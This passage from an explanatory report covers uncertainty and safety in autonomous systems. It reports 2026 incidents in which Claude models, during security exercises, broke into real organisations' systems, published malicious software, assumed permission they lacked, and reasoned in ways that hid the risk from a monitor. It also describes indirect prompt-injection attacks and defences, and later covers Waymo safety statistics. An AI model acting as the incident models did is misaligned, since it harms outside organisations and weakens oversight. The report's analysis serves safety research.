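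A method that works for one robot and one attentive person could overload a fleet's helpers. When Ren and colleagues replaced KnowNo's language model with GPT-3.5, which was worse at choosing between the options, the system still met its target but needed help 86 per cent of the time. Unfamiliar surroundings could also make many robots ask for help more often at the same time. Suppose 100 robots each make one decision a minute and normally ask for help with about 10 per cent of them. If a shared problem raises that to 45 per cent, the 30 helpers in the queue example will start to fall behind within the first minute.

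## Language-model agents in unfamiliar settings

Software agents built on language models also have to decide when to continue, stop or ask. An agent reads text and calls tools, often over hundreds of steps, such as opening an email, searching a website, or running a program and reading the result. A car's developers write down its operating limits, but an agent's user may describe a task in two sentences without saying which computers, accounts or files are off limits. The agent's inputs are mostly text, which may come from its user, a stranger's web page or another program. The agent also has a belief about whether the setting is real or a test.

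### Mistaking the internet for a simulation

In 2026 several Claude models got this last belief wrong, or acted as if it did not matter. Their developer, Anthropic, disclosed three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 9 September it added a fourth and analysed the causes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

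Each of the four models was doing a security exercise in which it had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computer. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The instructions did not say which systems were part of the exercise. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and all four models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

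| Model | What it said about its targets | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out while the model was preparing another attack |
| Internal research model | Part of a sealed copy of the internet | The model recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
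| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | The model reached its limit on text |

Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In July the company had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have judged the models' beliefs by their own statements. It now faulted the models for *biased reasoning* (reading evidence selectively to justify an action) and *recklessness* (pursuing a task even when this could do harm).

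The evidence for bias is strong. When Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in its written reasoning for only 1 per cent of its actions. The internal research model did better, but it read only 31 per cent of its observations as signs of a real system, compared with 66 per cent for a separate copy.

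The error resembles a car's rejection of a correct distance reading because it contradicts a prediction. The car's prediction becomes less certain with each rejection, whereas Mythos 5 mostly became more certain. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the software, almost none did.

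### Belief, permission and momentum

A more accurate belief would not have been enough to stop Mythos 5. Anthropic edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of replays, roughly the same as without the edit. Its decisions were at fault as well as its beliefs. The model abandoned its original route only when a message explicitly stated that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

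Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission. It acted against the company in about 69 per cent of replays, and evidence that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice prohibiting access cut the figure to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The model had not considered who gave it permission, and when Anthropic asked, it answered every time that it had none.

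Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. A limit stated only at the start of a task with more than a thousand steps may therefore have little effect by the end.

A model's biased reasoning can also mislead safeguards that rely on it, much as a faulty sensor can mislead every system that uses it. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 per cent when it could not.

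### When doubt should stop an agent

By the stop-or-go threshold, even slight doubt should have been enough reason to stop. With the losses from the earlier example, 1 for stopping and 1,000 for wrongly continuing, an agent should take an irreversible step only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the step is harmless.

In one replay, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and the model answered 5 per cent. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to between 1 and 2 per cent, or less. Even 1 per cent is ten times the 0.1 per cent that the rule allows with these stakes.

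The rule can also fail if the model changes the probability to suit its decision, as it did in this exchange. When Anthropic challenged similar admissions of possible harm, the model went back to claiming certainty in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. The model also defended its next step, registering a throwaway account, as harmless in itself. An agent can divide almost any harmful plan into steps that each look harmless, so the rule has to apply to the whole plan.

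For irreversible steps, a safer design would treat every setting as real, regardless of the agent's estimate, and require a list of permitted systems from someone authorized to give permission. This would address both Opus 4.7's mistake and Mythos 5's.

An agent that doubts everything can be too slow to be useful. If a person spends a minute approving each step of a 200-step task, the approvals take more than three hours. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that unhelpfulness is not automatically safe and criticises unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks.

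The same concern influenced Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version with tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it was blocked, but suspected that these tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic instead released a version trained without those tasks and with penalties for unnecessary questions, partly because employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic no longer thinks the tasks were a major cause of laziness, and now considers removing them a mistake.

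Under the threshold rule, an agent needs less confidence for actions that can do less harm. If reading a public web page could do at most 2 units of harm and pausing does 1 unit, the agent needs to be only 50 per cent sure before reading it. If five of the 200 steps are irreversible, a person has to approve only those five. This depends on identifying those steps correctly, which is easier for a bank transfer than for a small change to shared software.

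### Instructions hidden in data

Requiring permission creates another problem, because anyone can write that something is permitted. An agent receives both its user's request and the contents of a stranger's email as text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) defines *prompt injection* as an attack that uses crafted inputs to make a language model follow unintended instructions. In an *indirect* injection, the attacker puts these inputs in material that the agent will read, such as a web page. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a bill that contains a hidden line telling the agent to send the money elsewhere.

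An agent has to judge separately whether a source is likely to be right and whether it has the authority to give instructions. Discounting a source according to its reliability addresses only the first question. For example, a supplier's bill may be the best evidence of how much the user owes, but it does not authorize the agent to pay.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes instructions from information. Claude should take instructions from Anthropic, the businesses that build products with it and their users, with roughly decreasing trust. It should treat everything else, including documents, search results and replies from other agents, as information, even if the text contains commands. Claude should be suspicious of unverified messages that claim higher authority, but less so if they ask for more caution. This exception makes sense because a false reason to stop usually does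 less harm than a false reason to act, though an attacker could still use false warnings to obstruct the agent's work.

A model may not follow such guidance reliably, so researchers test other defences. AgentDojo, a common benchmark, has 97 user tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work, with hostile instructions planted in the data. In *PromptArmor* (2025), attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 54.5 per cent of the time. Repeating the user's request reduced the success rate to 29.9 per cent, which fits Anthropic's finding about recent reminders. A filter that used GPT-4.1 to find and remove planted instructions reduced the rate to zero.

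That zero applies only to the attacks in the test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which attackers who adapted to the defences got past them. Filters can also block useful work. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o under attack completed 61 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without a defence, but only 32 per cent with an injection detector. Some failures result from flaws in the benchmark. In one task, the planted text overwrites the bill, so even an agent that ignores the attack cannot tell what to pay.

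CaMeL, a design from 2025, does not depend on recognising hostile text. It separates planning from reading:

1. One language model sees the user's request, but not the untrusted data, and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads the untrusted data and extracts values such as an amount or an account number.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its origin.
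4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules.

The hidden line in the bill cannot add a payment to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received that line. The bill could still supply a false account number, but a rule could block payments to any account the user had not approved. As in the Simplex architecture, a simple checker limits what a complicated component can do. The program could still pay a false amount if the rules let the bill determine how much to pay.

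According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL is much more secure on AgentDojo than several simpler defences, including repeating the user's request, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that the restricted form of Python in which CaMeL writes its programs still has features that prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. Separating the planner from the data also makes the agent less flexible. If a user asks it to "do what this email says", the instructions are in data that the planner must not read. A plan made in advance is also harder to adapt to unexpected data.

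### Knowing when not to answer

Even when nobody is trying to deceive it, an agent may not have enough information. A dog owner might ask how much medicine to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lacked necessary details, and others rested on a false premise, had no known answer or depended on recent events. A model could pass by saying it did not know, pointing out the problem or asking for clarification.

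The models did very well on one set of questions with no known answer, but on one medical set they almost never abstained when they should have. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models they came from. They often invented details missing from the question, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A carefully written instruction helped. These models are now old, so the results are better evidence of the effects of that training than of how often current models abstain.

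*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can internally represent a problem as unsolvable without stating this in their output. Anthropic found weak signs of something similar in Mythos 5. In 19 per cent of the actions where the model described its setting as simulated, a tool that translates its internal activity into text described the setting as real. The tool can produce text that doesn't match the model's internal activity, so this does not prove that the model represented the setting as real.

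One explanation is that tests reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p*, so it is never worse than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

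They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The average score from answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90 per cent, a mistake loses 9 points, so a model that is 75 per cent sure would lose 1.5 points on average by answering. This is the stop-or-go rule again. A needless "I don't know" gives up the one point a correct answer would have earned.

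Scoring cannot fully explain these errors, because models also make errors before anyone trains them to do well on such tests. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model at that stage should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that people who rate answers during training prefer those that agree with them. It also cites a proof that no language model can avoid false answers on every possible input. The proof does not rule out models abstaining much more often, and the paper cites evidence that they have usable signals of their own uncertainty.

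The argument about scoring also applies to agents. SWE-bench, one of the ten benchmarks, gives credit for a software repair only if the repair passes the tests, so an agent that correctly reports that it cannot finish gets the same score as one that breaks something. Training can instead reward agents for stopping when appropriate. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 with more tasks of this kind, and that version's median score for biased reasoning was 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The released model's median was 4.

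### Stopping, asking and quitting

Anthropic's constitution gives Claude a default for unclear situations. If departing from what its users or operators want seems justified, Claude should choose the most cautious option available, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, rather than take drastic action on its own. The reasons include that Claude has a limited view of the wider situation, that someone may be deceiving it, and that a plausible chain of reasoning may lead it to a harmful conclusion. The last reason closely matches what went wrong with Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

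Under the constitution, Claude should also raise concerns before starting a task, just as a surgeon with concerns should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through. An agent that stops while moving a company's records could leave them split between two systems, so it should check its permissions before it begins and, like a self-driving car, have a stable state to stop in.

Anthropic's tests in September 2026 suggest that newer models stop more often, but not in every situation. The first two rows of the table come from new simulations. For the other two, each model took over an incident transcript just before a harmful step, and the figures are approximate.

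| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a severely harmful action in a simulated security exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Tried to leave its test environment during other coding work | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Held back in the Mythos 5 incident | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Held back in the internal research model's incident | 38% | 0% | 75% |

In the simulated security exercise, the two newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly saying that the setting was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real one. The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident with Mythos 5, in a test where, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had internet access by design. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic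 disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested.

Agents also stop more readily if they have an acceptable way to quit. Anthropic replayed the incident involving the internal research model, adding an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. When the replay began at the point where the model discovered that its target had gone offline, it quit within four turns every time. When the replay began later, after the model had started debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time.

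An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable during a test. It recognised that it could not finish and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software kept the session running. It tried to give up seven more times, and during the same session it broke into an outside organisation's system. Anthropic now requires outside testers to confirm whether their tasks are impossible, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

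## Arguing that a system is safe in situations nobody foresaw

Operating limits, monitors, fallbacks and human helpers each remove some risk, but developers have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable before a system goes into service. They do this in a safety case, which starts with one broad claim, divides it into narrower ones and supports each with evidence such as test results.

### Inside and outside the limits

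In the SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues begin with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They divide this into two claims, one about autonomous operation inside the defined operating context and one about everything outside it.

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | What developers must also justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | The system mitigates every hazardous scenario | Analysis of its decisions and its interactions with its surroundings | That the list of scenarios is complete and correct |
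| Inside | The design satisfies the safe operating concept | Requirements, design reviews, failure analysis and tests | That following the concept would mitigate the hazards |
| Outside | The system remains sufficiently safe | Tests of boundary recognition, of moves in and out, and of the minimum risk strategy | That the strategy suits the conditions outside |

The *safe operating concept* specifies how the system must behave, given its surroundings and hazards. Developers break it down into requirements for each level of the design. For example, a delivery robot's concept might require it to stop before it reaches a person. One level down, this could become requirements to detect people 5 metres away and to stop within 3 metres. For each requirement, the developers give evidence at that level that the requirement is met, pass the requirement down to the next level, or do both. At every level,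 they also look for new ways the system could fail, such as a camera that keeps sending the same picture.

An argument like this can be logically valid and still reach a false conclusion if someone left a hazard off the list. Hawkins and colleagues therefore mark *assurance claim points* at parts of the safety case where developers must argue separately for confidence, including the list of hazardous scenarios and the definition of the operating context. They take the meaning of "sufficiently safe" as given, but note that it is hard to define. For instance, people may tolerate less risk from a machine than from a person, and autonomy brings new risks as well as benefits.

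The towed pickup in Phoenix shows where an unknown situation would enter this structure. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the cars had left their operating limits, so the outside branch would not have helped. The weak point was the claim that the developers had found every hazardous scenario. Developers can support that claim with careful analysis, but they cannot check a list against hazards nobody has thought of. They can use statistics to estimate how much danger remains in the area that ISO 21448 calls unknown and hazardous.

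### Miles without a failure

The simplest estimate uses the distance a system has driven without failing. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of *λ* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*λn*). Engineers can reject any rate at which so long a clean record would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is:

*λ* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

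In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than the national average. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. Deaths would count no matter who caused the crash, because the national rate includes every death.

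This calculation is now practical because fleets are large enough. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that autumn. By 2026 the company was reporting data from 170 million driverless miles. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars, the upper bound at that distance would be about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, still above the human rate. The remaining 105 million miles would take a year at two million miles a week, or less if the fleet grows.

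Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up sooner. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites Waymo's figures of 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. It adds that two independent analyses support the claim that the cars are safer. Rivers cites a later Waymo figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. This is strong evidence about the average mile Waymo has driven.

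Applying the formula to the next mile assumes that the software stays the same, but the software changes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others intended to do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then determined that they were blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The 100 million miles driven by July contained no evidence about this behaviour, because it appeared only with the new release. Most of the code stays the same between updates, so restarting the count each time would be too strict, but the formula does not show how much the earlier miles should count.

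The places where the vehicles drive must also stay the same. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links the company's expansion to 15 American cities with a stream of new and unexpected situations. Suppose a fleet has driven 99 million miles in cities and 1 million on motorways, all without a failure. The overall bound is 3 failures per 100 million miles, but the bound for motorways alone is 100 times higher, at 3 per million. A company that moved most of its driving to motorways could not rely on the overall figure.

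Finally, the formula assumes that failures are independent. The San Francisco power cut affected hundreds of cars on the same evening, and an earthquake would do the same. Even a hundred million miles driven without an earthquake would provide almost no information about how the cars drive during one.

### Estimating the unseen from what happened once

The Good–Turing estimate addresses new kinds of event directly. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codebreaking. If *N*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once among *N* events, then:

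probability that the next event is of a new kind ≈ *N*₁/*N*

If an event is the only one of its kind in the log, it would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The share of such events is therefore a good guess at how often the next event will be of a new kind. In an illustrative log of 10,000 unusual events, 20 are of kinds that occurred only once, so the estimate is 20/10,000, or 0.2 per cent. If the fleet logs another 10,000 unusual events next month, up to about 20 of them should be of kinds it has never recorded.

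This is more useful than a distance driven without failures because it estimates how much the developers have yet to see. But the estimate depends on how they sort events into kinds. If they file every closed motorway lane under one heading, a police roadblock is a repeat, but if they separate cones, ramp signs and roadblocks, each may be a kind seen only once. With finer headings, the same log of 10,000 events could contain 200 kinds seen only once, which would raise the estimate to 2 per cent.

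The log also contains only events that somebody or something noticed. A car that drives past a closure sign without recognising it may record an ordinary trip. A new city brings a different mix of events, so a log from Phoenix provides little information about snow in a northern city. New software can create kinds of failure that were impossible before, as it did with the school buses. The estimate also measures how often new events occur, not how dangerous they are, so a new kind of carnival float counts as much as a collapsing bridge.

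### Starting from a partial belief

Engineers usually know something about a system before it drives its first mile, because they have analysed the design and tested it in simulation. Bayesian methods can include this knowledge, but they normally need a full prior distribution, which gives a weight to every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify one. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and others developed for safety-critical software, requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs. It then uses the most pessimistic distribution consistent with them.

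Suppose the assessor has a confidence of *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than a target *ε*, and wants to show that it is below a less demanding limit *p*. In the worst case, a good system fails at exactly *ε* and a bad one at just over *p*, because these two are the hardest to tell apart. After *n* miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least:

*θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)]

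The table uses the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the limit and a tenth of that as the target. The levels of prior confidence are illustrative.

| Confidence in the target beforehand | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence needs little more than a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. One who starts at 50 per cent needs slightly more than 275 million. An assessor who is already 95 per cent confident needs no driving at all, which is the danger shown in the last row.

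The prior confidence therefore needs its own argument, just as the hazard list does. It comes mostly from analysis and tests of situations that the developers foresaw, so it is least reliable for unknown ones. Stating it as a number lets a regulator challenge it and also helps in assessing new software. If the assessor is only 90 per cent sure that an update is no worse than the last version, confidence in the update cannot exceed 90 per cent until it has its own record or other evidence supports it.

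### Koopman's long tail

Developers often improve a self-driving car by driving it until something unexpected happens, fixing the problem and driving on. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, who later criticised Waymo's handling of the power cut, argued that this may never make the car safe enough if there are very many kinds of unexpected event, each extremely rare.

Suppose two fleets each meet a dangerous surprise once every 2 million miles, and each company fixes every kind of surprise perfectly the first time it occurs. The first fleet faces 50 kinds of surprise and the second faces 50,000.

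| | 50 kinds | 50,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Kinds fixed after 300 million miles | About 48 | About 150 |
| Dangerous surprises then | One per 40 million miles | One per 2 million miles |

The second company has made three times as many repairs, so it would look more diligent if we counted repairs, but it is hardly any safer. We can distinguish the fleets with the Good–Turing estimate if the companies keep logging repeats of the problems they have fixed. After 300 million miles, each log would contain about 150 surprises. About 5 per cent of those in the first log would be the only example of their kind, compared with nearly all of those in the second.

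Waymo answers such doubts with its crash record and the claim that its software keeps improving. When the company learns from one car, it can update all of them, which no human driver can do. A stronger reply is that a car does not need to understand a situation to avoid hitting anything in it. In the school-bus recall, Waymo pointed out that cars wrongly passing the bus could still detect people and avoid collisions, and no collisions occurred. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a child ran out from behind a parked SUV and a Waymo car hit her. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before impact, and that by its own model an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that her injuries were minor.

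This reply seems right about many surprises, and it explains how a car can have a good average record and still make odd mistakes. It is weaker where avoiding obstacles is not enough. For example, a car that enters a lane closed for road works may have a clear path until a worker steps out from behind a lorry. The crash record also does not settle Koopman's point about rare disasters, because a few hundred million miles contain too few of them to estimate how often they happen.

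### Whether the school-bus fix worked

The SACE guidance covers only work done before a system enters service. Afterwards, developers have to keep checking whether the claims in the safety case still hold. Waymo's school-bus problem shows that such checks can work quickly, but that it is hard to confirm a repair.

Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September 2025. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the corrected software reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, when it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault.

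The violations continued. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. By the end of that month, the Austin school district had documented 23 violations. On 6 November NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a repair was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the agency's filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but the agency keeps the total confidential. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to know what caused the later incidents. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over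 school bus safety violations*.

Neither statement shows whether the fix helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete. If NHTSA's count covers the roughly 36 school weeks that followed, most incidents could fall after the repair even if the weekly rate had dropped by almost three quarters. If Waymo also had more cars on the road by then, the rate per car could have dropped further. Waymo's figure is weak evidence because the months since March include the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and acts on it. The evidence does show that the repair did not end the behaviour, though the later incidents may have had a different cause from the one Waymo removed.

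Waymo could produce much better evidence, because its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 encounters in a row without a violation would show with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate was below one in 10,000. At an illustrative 3,000 encounters a week, that would take ten weeks. Outsiders cannot do the calculation because they know neither the number of encounters nor the number of violations.

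### Closed lanes and a hidden police officer

Closed motorway lanes are a harder test because the cars meet them less often and the closures vary more. In NHTSA's report on the summer recall, Waymo says it restricted motorway driving after the construction-zone incidents in Phoenix in April, until it had improved how the fleet learned of closures. After further construction-zone incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area in May, it restricted motorway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to motorways on 25 June.

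According to Rivers, Waymo's next recall report lists eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. One car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove on the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless motorway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then withdrew its cars from motorways nationwide and filed the recall on 19 November, with no collisions or injuries reported and no permanent remedy yet.

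If there had been no such incident in the 14 weeks between 25 June and 1 October, the upper bound on the rate would have been about one incident every five weeks, which is poor evidence that a repair has worked. The 11 incidents in the next six weeks would be far above that bound. The most likely reason is that the incidents are not independent. Five happened on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. The cars share their software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next to arrive is likely to as well.

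Waymo's recall over police hand signals, filed on the same day, began with a single crash, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes from the company's filing. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The car had read the signal correctly but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight.

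The designers had foreseen police officers, but perhaps not one who disappears from view halfway through an instruction. Monitoring identified this scenario after one crash. The updates began in mid-September and reached the last cars on 6 November, six months after the collision. Because the combination is so rare, showing from road data that this repair works will take much longer than it would for school buses. Waymo can recreate the combination on a test track or in simulation, which gives good evidence about that case but less about others that nobody has foreseen.

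### The UN regulation

The UN rules of 24 June 2026 for fully automated vehicles require both a safety case and later monitoring. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the rules rely more on these two requirements and the manufacturer's safety management than on tests with pass marks.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft, summarizes the main duties. The manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. It must describe the vehicle's operating limits, identify hazards, test the vehicle on tracks, on real roads and in simulation, and prove that the simulations are credible. Auditors check how the manufacturer manages safety over the vehicle's whole life. Once vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must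 monitor them, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what it learns to revise its hazard analysis. The vehicles must also record data for investigators.

The draft set no numerical limit on risk. UN News reports that the vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human, but manufacturers largely choose what evidence to present for this in their safety cases. That flexibility makes sense because no single test could cover unknown situations. However, authorities must then be able to judge a statistical argument, including whether a record from old software or another city is still valid evidence.

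The drafters ran into the problem of incomplete lists themselves. In May they considered a proposal to add animals to the definition of other road users. An annex to the draft already listed animal behaviours, but some experts asked whether the change would require a car to respond to insects. The drafters postponed the question to a later meeting.

The regulation on vehicle approval is due to take effect in January 2027, because the six-month period for objections began on 30 July and runs to the end of January. François Guichard, the secretary of the working party behind the rules, also told the news agency AFP that he expected them to take effect that month. At the time of the vote, UN News expected the rules to take effect in roughly one month, which may refer to the start of the objection period, about five weeks after the vote.

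That date applies only to countries in a 1958 agreement, which accept each other's vehicle approvals. Thirteen countries, including the United States, China and Canada, voted to add the same requirements to a separate agreement from 1998. Under that agreement, each country decides through its own process whether to make the rules law. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not.
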